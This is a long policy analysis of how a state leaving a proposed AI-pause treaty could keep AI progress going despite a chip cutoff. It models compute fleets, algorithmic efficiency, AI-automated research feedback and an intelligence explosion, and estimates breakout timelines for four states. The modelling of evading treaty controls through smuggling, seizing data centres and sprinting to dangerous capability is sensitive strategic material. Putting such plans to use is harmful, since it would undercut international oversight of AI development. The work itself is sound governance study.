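Against China, the coalition needs all of the first five. Against an importer, the most important members are the United States, Taiwan and China, plus any country with enough data centres to rent out a large cluster. Germany also matters in a long contest, because ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for optics.

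Each supplier would be tempted to keep selling, and the temptation would grow as others stopped. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market. It assumes that companies in Europe, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself could pick up the lost sales. That assumption holds only if the United States doesn't use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The rule has been a powerful way for the United States to make foreign suppliers comply with its controls.

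If the United States withdrew, the coalition could no longer rely on that rule, and the United States could use it against them. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that supplies much of their design software and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan would be taking an enormous risk, because it also relies on the United States for weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. That would give Taiwan leverage, but it might not dare to use it. Even a united cutoff would do little for the first two years, because the United States already has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute.

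If Taiwan withdrew, a cutoff would be easier to agree on but would also end the coalition's main source of new processors. The coalition could do without them for a while if it had paused its own AI development, but it would be under pressure to make a deal if it still needed chips for hospitals, cars and phones.

### Rare earths, gallium and the 2025 dispute

Retaliation can persuade a government to end a cutoff early. The 2025 dispute between the United States and China is the clearest example. In April, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths (metals used in strong magnets) and many of the magnets. Within about two months, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production lines for lack of magnets.

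In late May the United States added restrictions of its own, including the ban on chip-design software described in the first section. It lifted the ban five weeks later, as part of a truce in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. China had therefore used its control of rare earths to regain access to the software.

The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. In October China announced much wider controls, including case-by-case review of rare earths for making advanced chips. After Trump met Xi on 30 October, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium to the United States. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, which manufacturers use in radar, LEDs and power electronics.

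China has also retaliated against the Netherlands by withholding ordinary chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers warned of shutdowns within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A treaty coalition would need the same government to keep ASML's machines and engineers out of China.

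This kind of pressure could grow. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that a surge in Chinese production could put other makers of basic chips out of business and that such dependence can take years to undo. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies just over 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials but has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic and recommends building mineral reserves and approving second suppliers in advance. A coalition could do both before any member left.

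These measures would hurt the coalition's carmakers and arms manufacturers, whose governments might then relax the chip cutoff. A withdrawing state with a two-year plan would gain a lot if they did so after six months. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls even now, without a treaty.

Unlike the governments of 2025, a paused coalition would be trying to prevent what it saw as a catastrophe, so it might accept factory closures that no government would accept over tariffs.

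### Which economy would suffer more?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It modeled a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies, using input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other.

The tables are useful because most industries buy chips inside other products. Suppose carmakers spend 2 cents of each dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronics, and chips make up 30 percent of the value of the electronics. The carmakers' exposure is then 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 cents, more than twice the 2 cents they spend on chips directly. Economists usually account for all such links at once by calculating (I − A)^−1, where I is the identity matrix and A lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output.

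China's exposure is probably higher because so many of the world's electronics pass through its factories. Calculations like this usually assume that companies cannot switch to other inputs, so they are more accurate for the first few months of a shortage than for the third year.

The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* looks at the materials that go into microelectronics and finds the United States disproportionately exposed to exporters of processed inputs, especially China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the EU. China generally depends less on its suppliers, though it relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. A shortage of processed materials would therefore hurt the United States more than China, even though a shortage of chips would hurt China more.

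This suggests that China would suffer more economically if all chip trade stopped. But the harm would be spread across its whole economy, and a sprint to train advanced AI needs only a small part of that economy. A government willing to ration phones and cars could keep its AI data centres running through a severe recession.

### Can a coalition work without every country?

MIRI argues that a coalition of treaty members could keep outsiders from training leading AI models, as long as it controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The supply chain is so narrow that outsiders could not build their own chips, and a country without large numbers of chips could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. The coalition would check how members' clusters were used, which would stop outsiders from renting them.

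The draft treaty is also meant to keep knowledge from leaving member states. Members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to do it could face arrest, and former AI developers would be offered paid work on safer projects. If an outsider still made progress towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

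MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips join the coalition, and names the United States and China as key, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The argument is therefore convincing for most countries, which have few chips and no way to make more. Russia's experience supports it, since Russia received about 1,100 smuggled servers in five months without becoming a leader in AI.

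The strongest objection is that better methods keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need only about 3,000 after five years, which smugglers could easily supply. MIRI accepts that this could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects that a state with little compute would need many years to get that far. The coalition could also lower its limits on training and cluster size as methods improved.

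That answer is much weaker for a state that leaves with its chips. Such a state has enough compute to do the research itself, and neither wear nor export controls would reduce its stock of chips much in the first two years. MIRI's plan relies on the final steps of the ladder, sabotage and seizure, to stop such a state, and these would be most dangerous to use against a nuclear power such as the United States or China.

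## Turning a fixed stock of chips into capability gains

A cutoff removes most of what has driven recent AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the yearly growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it) into three factors. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold growth a year.

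A state that can't buy chips loses the first two factors, except through chips it makes or smuggles. It can still gain from the third, more efficient methods. If methods become three times as efficient, 100,000 chips do the work of 300,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) counts a further threefold yearly gain from improving models after their main training, for example by teaching them to use tools. That figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and many of these improvements use more computing power each time the model runs.

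A treaty that caps the size of training runs keeps a state from using its chips fully. After leaving, the state gets a one-off jump in capability as its training runs grow from the treaty's cap to the largest its fleet allows. Further gains depend on finding better methods for the same chips.

### The jump from the cap to the fleet's limit

The MIRI draft caps new training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A fleet of 100,000 H100e can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 300 times that limit.

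METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that when methods stay the same, the time horizon grows with training compute to the power 0.454. A training run 300 times larger would then raise the time horizon by a factor of 300^0.454, or about 13, from one hour to 13 hours, for example. That is a little over two years of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled every seven months.

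| Chips in one run | Size of a 90-day run, compared with the cap | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 H100e | 300 times | 13-fold |
| 240,000 H100e | 750 times | 20-fold |
| 1.1 million H100e | 3,500 times | 41-fold |

The table compares each new model with one trained at the cap. Most states would start from a better model than that, because the MIRI draft lets members keep their old models. If a state's best old model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a new run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would raise the time horizon by only about 65 percent. If the state had to delete its strongest old models, as the September 2026 pause proposal would probably require, the gain would be larger, but the state would start from a weaker model.

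Training for longer is a poor way to extend the jump. Doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute, so a fleet that reached a given time horizon in 90 days would need 414 days to double it and more than five years to double it again. If each doubling can take no more than a year, a state that relied only on longer runs would stall after the initial 90-day run.

### A model of progress when compute slows

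Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to AI progress if companies could no longer expand their computing power so quickly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon in minutes, and C is training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, expressed as a multiplier on training compute, so AC is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, t is time in years and E is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

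The exponent λ determines how strongly experimental compute affects the rate at which A rises. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles that rate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given amount of experimenting adds the same absolute amount to A each year, however good the methods already are. Raising A from 1 to 2 doubles efficiency, but raising it from 2 to 3 increases efficiency by only 50%.

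From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues show that if both equations hold, F must be a power law and the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

They tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. If the power law holds, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, at the same slope in both families. A single shared slope explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the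 same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied among them. Adjusting for such differences raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families. The line bends slightly at the top, which suggests that extra compute may yield smaller gains at larger scales. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

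Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Allowing for the bend makes some delays much longer. For one-week tasks, the delay grows from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates may already be too late, since a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and others cites extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The size of the delay is more useful than the dates for estimating the effect of a cutoff. That delay comes from only a slowdown, with OpenAI's compute still growing throughout the forecast.

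### What happens when compute stops growing

The proportional rule describes long-run progress. It gives zero progress for a withdrawing state because the state's compute is not growing, but it leaves out the adjustment after compute growth changes. This adjustment lasts only months while compute is growing fast, but for a state with a fixed fleet it takes up the entire second phase. The second equation describes how the adjustment proceeds over time.

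If E is constant, everything in that equation except A is fixed, so dA/dt = kA^(1−β), where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and integrating gives:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βkt

The initial growth rate, g₀, is dA/dt divided by A at the start, which equals k ÷ A(0)^β. Dividing the whole equation by A(0)^β then gives:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g₀ the natural logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. With β = 1, efficiency on a fixed stock of chips grows by a factor of 1 + 1.25 × 3, or about 4.8, over three years. If growth had continued at 3.5-fold a year, the gain would have been 43-fold. The next table, which is only illustrative, shows how the gain depends on β.

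| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 5.1× | 8.3× | 17× |
| 1 | 2.3× | 3.5× | 4.8× | 7.3× |
| 2 | 1.9× | 2.5× | 2.9× | 3.7× |
| Growth never slows | 3.5× | 12× | 43× | 525× |

Values of β between 0.5 and 1 seem more likely than 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of λ/β, the return to research effort, with central values between about 0.8 and 4. If λ is 1, those correspond to a β between 0.25 and 1.2, but none of the estimates isolates the effect of experimental compute.

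The starting rate is just as uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year around the estimate of 3.5-fold. With β = 1, that interval gives a three-year gain of between 3-fold and 12-fold. The estimate also covers the whole industry outside China. Companies in that industry learn from one another, so a single state working alone would probably start more slowly.

In terms of time horizon, the gains from methods look small compared with the jump. A 4.8-fold efficiency gain multiplies the horizon by 4.8^0.454, or about 2, in three years. At the old pace, the horizon would have doubled five times over the same period.

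With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before: about 10 months, then 19, then 38. If progress counts as stalled when the next doubling takes more than a year, it stalls after the first doubling. With β = 0.5, the doublings take 8, 11 and 16 months, so progress stalls after the second, about 19 months into the cutoff.

All this assumes that the state runs as many experiments as before. If it moved three-quarters of its experimental compute into one large training run and left it there, then with λ = 1 the starting rate would fall by three-quarters and the three-year gain would be 1.9-fold. The state would gain more by returning those chips to research after the run.

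Hiring more researchers would help only a little. In a version of the model that includes staff, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that people account for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI, whose staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute stops growing, the time horizon in that version doubles about every five years in the long run. AI agents that did the researchers' work could change this result, because a state could add agents much faster than it could hire people.

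### Methods that pay off only at a larger scale

The calculation applies a single efficiency figure to training runs of any size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that most past efficiency gains varied with the size of the run.

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a small modern model with older methods and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With others from the published literature included, the total was still below 100-fold.

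They then repeated the comparison at several scales. The largest change of the period was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and 1/29 to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

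A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, and much less in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the trend across several orders of magnitude. The estimates also end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the gap between the trends by 25 percent.

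*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes frontier progress mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the industry contributed 7.5-fold. It found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A state whose engineers were far behind could therefore gain more by learning or stealing existing methods than by doing years of its own research.

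Scale-dependent methods would increase the gains in the first phase and reduce them in the second. When a state moves from runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs 300 times larger, methods that barely helped under the cap may become useful. Once its runs reach the limit of its fleet, it can get no further gains from this source. Suppose, pessimistically, that 88 percent of future efficiency growth also depended on larger runs. If efficiency would otherwise grow 3.5-fold a year, the remaining 12 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale, would amount to growth of only about 16 percent a year.

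Finding new methods would also be harder. An idea that works only in large runs may look useless in a small test, and the state would have no larger fleet of chips to try it on.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

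They also suggest why this may be too pessimistic. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A developer that knew its compute would not grow might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. A withdrawing state would have a strong reason to do the same, but no large AI company has been in that position for long, so nobody knows how much the state would find.

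### Could AI researchers keep progress going?

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiments rather than labour limit progress. They knew this rules out self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff. If AI can do that, progress on a fixed stock of chips might never stall.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They multiply three terms:

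1. the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, which they put at about 1
2. the gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability, which nobody has measured well
3. the units of capability gained as efficiency improves, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the two terms is greater than 1. Because the first term is 6.5, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent more research for each unit of capability.

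The units come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, so a model that took only the easy test can be compared with one that took only the hard test. A single number hides differences between coding and other skills.

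For the second term, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 units higher. Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 units, each unit raised productivity by about 9 percent (1.09^16 is roughly 4). Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 units, which at 9 percent each raises research effort by nearly half, less than the doubling required.

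Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per unit to rise as models improve. So the condition probably didn't hold in early 2026 but could hold later.

Feedback below the threshold would still help a withdrawing state. With 9 percent instead of 15 percent, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. In the fixed-fleet formula, feedback of strength s replaces β with β(1 − s), because AI's extra research offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 1 and s = 0.6, efficiency rises about tenfold in three years, compared with 4.8-fold without feedback. At s = 1, the slowdown disappears and efficiency rises 43-fold.

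Tadepalli's estimate is much closer to that point. His model also holds chips and human staff fixed. In it, AI can help with research by learning to do more kinds of research task or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it has already learned, and research accelerates only if both happen. If AI writes code a thousand times faster but people must still choose every experiment, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do every task but never gets more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find.

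Recent trends suggest that AI is learning new tasks fast enough for progress to accelerate, with a return of 3.45. Progress accelerates above a return of 1 and holds steady at 1. The return for efficiency is much closer to that threshold, at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99.

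This differs from the 0.6 above partly because Tadepalli estimates how strong the feedback becomes as AI takes over more of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it has been since early 2025. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the limited compute for experiments and training runs, which is the basis of Whitfill and colleagues' model. A state with a fixed stock of chips always faces that limit, so 49 percent is probably too high for it.

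Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The survey behind the 9 percent estimate dates from April, before most of that increase. They estimate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, returns stayed at the 1.2 to 1.9 found in one set of historical data, and no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

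Automated researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that is buying chips can add agents without cutting experiments, but a state under a cutoff has to divide its fixed supply between the two.

Adding more agents may also bring diminishing returns. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

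Time also limits progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) emphasises the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If that time can't shrink, progress can be extremely fast, but it can't approach infinity in a finite time, as some models of AI progress predict it will. A state that trained each new model for 90 days would get about four generations a year. It could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues think it's unclear how far that can go.

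A feedback strength of 0.6 seems a reasonable central case for a two-year estimate, with 0 as the low case and 1 as the high case. True acceleration should be a separate scenario because it has no stall date.

### What a research ban would leave untried

The MIRI draft bans much research into better AI methods, and Scher and colleagues say its hardware limits appear safe "at least when using AI algorithms from mid-2025". A state that leaves can start improving those algorithms immediately.

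In the second equation, the speed of progress depends on how far methods have already advanced, not on the date. A ban therefore leaves the easy discoveries for whoever resumes research first. If efficiency did not improve for five years while a state's experimental compute doubled, then with λ = 1 progress would resume at twice its old rate. If β = 1 also holds, efficiency would rise 8.5-fold in the first three years after research resumed, compared with 4.8-fold if experimental compute had not grown.

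Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a related case in which two rivals pause AI development but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower is six months behind the leader when the pause begins. If it secretly resumes immediately, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Capping chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would slow or stop this decline in catch-up time.

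A long ban would also hurt the withdrawing state. Its researchers would be out of practice, and no treaty member would have recent experience with training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Faults that appear only in large runs could spoil the first attempt. If each run took 90 days, one failure would use up about a quarter of a one-year sprint.

### One threshold may be enough

A state in a sprint can succeed without steady progress if it reaches one dangerous capability before it stalls or the coalition stops it. Whether it does depends mostly on whether a single jump in capability is big enough.

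The table shows how long a fleet of 100,000 H100e might take to reach three thresholds, each a multiple of the effective compute in a model trained at the cap. It assumes β = 1, efficiency that initially grows 3.5-fold a year, and a final run of 90 days. The times for the second and third thresholds cover only the research before that run.

| Threshold, compared with the cap | No feedback | Feedback of 0.6 | Feedback of 1 |
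|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 times | 29 days of training | 29 days of training | 29 days of training |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 26 years | 6.1 years | 2.8 years |

The jump alone takes the state to the first threshold, so it needs no new methods and a stall would come too late to matter. To reach the second, the state gets a factor of 300 from the jump and the remaining 3.3 from better methods, which takes one to two years in every column. The strength of the feedback makes a large difference only for the third. A coalition would therefore gain a lot from knowing how far its cap lies below the danger line, but nobody yet knows how much effective compute self-improving AI requires.

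If the other states stay within the treaty's limits, even slow progress widens the withdrawing state's lead. After its first 90-day run, the example state has a model with 300 times the effective compute of the largest new model members may train. After three years without feedback, the ratio is about 1,400. The lead over members' old models would be smaller.

A state that began behind would first have to catch up, which gets harder as the gap narrows. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That source shrinks as the follower catches up and disappears once it is ahead.

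The value of a lead depends on what the state can do with it. In Gan's model, the follower overtakes the leader during the leader's 36-month pause. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6, because its research is far more productive and it kept adding compute throughout the pause. The follower's breakout therefore fails if only the first to reach that level wins.

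A temporary lead might be enough if the state could use it before the others restarted. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The coalition could respond by lifting its own limits. The state's lead would then probably not last, because the coalition would still control the supply of new chips, but this response would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

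## Worked estimates for four kinds of state

One equation combines chips in hand, wear, home production and leaks, and gives the size of a state's fleet from one year to the next:

next year's fleet = this year's fleet × (1 − failure rate) + home production + leaks

Suppose a state has 1 million H100e, and each year it loses 3 percent of them, makes 50,000 and smuggles in 10,000. After one year it has 970,000 + 50,000 + 10,000 = 1,030,000.

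This section applies the equation to four states that leave a treaty at the end of 2026. The United States loses its Asian and European suppliers, and China loses all its foreign ones. The other two, both invented, are a Gulf state that hosts a very large foreign-owned data centre and a mid-sized European importer that owns some of its chips.

In all four estimates, a state stalls on the first day from which doubling its effective compute would take more than a year. Effective compute here means the size of the state's fleet times the efficiency of its methods. Counting whole doublings, as the previous section did, gives dates up to 11 months later. The one-off jump from the treaty's cap to the fleet's limit doesn't count, because it comes with the first training run.

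### The assumptions

Low, middle and high values are separated by slashes, and lists separated by commas run from the first year to the fifth.

| Input | United States | China | Gulf state | European importer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fleet (H100e) | 21 / 32 / 48 million | 2 / 3 / 4.5 million | 50,000 / 175,000 / 275,000 | 40,000 / 70,000 / 94,000 |
| Permanent failures a year | 9 / 3 / 1% | 9 / 3 / 1% | 9 / 3 / 1% | 9 / 3 / 1% |
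| Home production, low | None | 170,000, then none | None | None |
| Home production, middle | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 million | 400,000, then 200,000 a year | None | None |
| Home production, high | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 million | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 million | None | None |
| Leaks a year | 0 / 70,000 / 480,000 | 0 / 70,000 / 480,000 | 0 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 0 / 5,000 / 20,000 |

The estimate of the American stock uses a newer world total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that some 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100e. That seems high for July but reasonable for December, since about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship another 23 million in 2026. The American share of 72 percent is then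 32 million. The low and high values are two-thirds and one and a half times that, which is Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

American home production starts late because the country makes very little HBM. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, even for companies with full access to foreign machines. In the high case, production takes until the fifth year to reach the ceiling of 8 million H100e a year, which is estimated from Micron's share of world HBM.

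For China, the middle value is the 2 million H100e it had a year earlier plus Huawei's 2026 output. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million in spring 2026, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows that this includes chips rented abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented part at about 1 million in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China would lose all the rented chips on the first day of a cutoff, so its stock could be as low as 2 million.

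In the middle case, Chinese factories keep up their output for a year and then make half as much. In the low case, they stop after five months, as Fujian Jinhua did. In the high case, the government gives AI priority over phones, and factories expand using stockpiled machines.

The Gulf state has 300,000 H100e on its territory and owns 50,000 of them. Foreign companies own the other 250,000, which is the size Epoch AI projected for the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates in December 2026. The three cases assume that the state gets none, half or 90 percent of the foreign-owned chips working after it seizes the site. Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati company, as the real site's owner and OpenAI as its user, so the Emirates might keep more of the chips than the middle case assumes.

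The European importer has 100,000 H100e, of which its government and companies own 40,000. Applying the same three recovery rates to the other 60,000 gives totals of 40,000, 70,000 and 94,000. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, Europe would have about 1.3 million H100e, and the importer would have about 8 percent of that total.

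For the two small states, the high value for leaks is close to the rate at which AI servers reached Russia through one Indian company. For the United States and China, the middle value is the quantity smugglers would divert if they took the same share of world output as in 2025 after that output was capped. The high value is the quantity they diverted in 2025.

### The fleets over five years

The table gives each fleet in thousands of H100e. New chips count in full at the end of the year in which they arrive.

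| State and case | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States, low | 21,000 | 19,100 | 17,400 | 15,800 | 14,400 | 13,100 |
| United States, middle | 32,000 | 31,100 | 30,200 | 30,400 | 31,600 | 33,700 |
| United States, high | 48,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 | 54,000 | 59,900 | 67,800 |
| China, low | 2,000 | 1,990 | 1,810 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 1,360 |
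| China, middle | 3,000 | 3,380 | 3,550 | 3,710 | 3,870 | 4,020 |
| China, high | 4,500 | 5,940 | 7,860 | 10,300 | 13,100 | 16,500 |
| Gulf state, low | 50 | 46 | 41 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| Gulf state, middle | 175 | 175 | 175 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| Gulf state, high | 275 | 292 | 309 | 326 | 343 | 360 |
| European importer, low | 40 | 36 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| European importer, middle | 70 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
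| European importer, high | 94 | 113 | 132 | 151 | 169 | 187 |

Each low row combines every unfavourable value, and each high row combines every favourable one, so most real outcomes would fall well inside the range. Only a hidden defect like Titan's would push a fleet below its low row. If half of all chips failed in the fourth year, the United States would have about 6.5 million left at the end of its low case.

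In the middle cases, no fleet changes much. The American fleet shrinks by 5 percent in two years and then recovers. At a failure rate of 3 percent, the United States would need about 960,000 new H100e a year to replace failed chips, which is more than Huawei's output in 2026. China needs only 90,000, so even a damaged chip industry can make its fleet grow.

### The first 90-day run

Each state gives 60 percent of its fleet to its first run, and each H100e does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The table compares the runs with the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows what each state could do at its largest single site, assuming that the European importer's largest site has 30,000 working H100e.

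| State | Low | Middle | High | Largest single site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 39,000 times | 60,000 times | 90,000 times | 3,500 times |
| China | 3,700 times | 5,600 times | 8,400 times | 400 times |
| Gulf state | 93 times | 330 times | 510 times | 330 times |
| European importer | 75 times | 130 times | 175 times | 93 times |

All four states, even the European importer in its worst case, can train far above the ceiling within three months. The Gulf state's best case matches the training compute of Grok 4, which was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest of any run of known size in Epoch AI's overview.

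The first three columns assume a state can run all its training chips as one machine, which no state can do today. The American figure assumes 19 million chips working together, but the largest American site, Colossus 2, has 1.1 million. Epoch AI projected that two more, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, would reach about 1 million each by November 2026. Linking the three would allow a training run about 10,000 times the ceiling.

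China's chips are more scattered. Its largest site on Epoch AI's list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has about 130,000 H100e. If neither state could link its sites, China's first run would be only slightly larger than the Gulf state's, although China has 17 times as many chips. DayOne's data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia is more than twice the size of Zhangbei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was leasing much of DayOne's new capacity in Malaysia. The largest cluster available to Chinese companies may therefore be one that China would lose in a cutoff.

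### When each state would stall

The stall dates depend on how fast methods improve. In all three cases, efficiency initially grows 3.5-fold a year and ideas get harder to find at the same rate (β = 1). Feedback from AI researchers is zero in the low case, 0.6 in the middle case, and 1 in the high case.

| State | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | Under 1 month | 12 months | No stall in five years |
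| China | 2 months | 17 months | No stall in five years |
| Gulf state | Under 1 month | 14 months | No stall in five years |
| European importer | Under 1 month | 16 months | No stall in five years |

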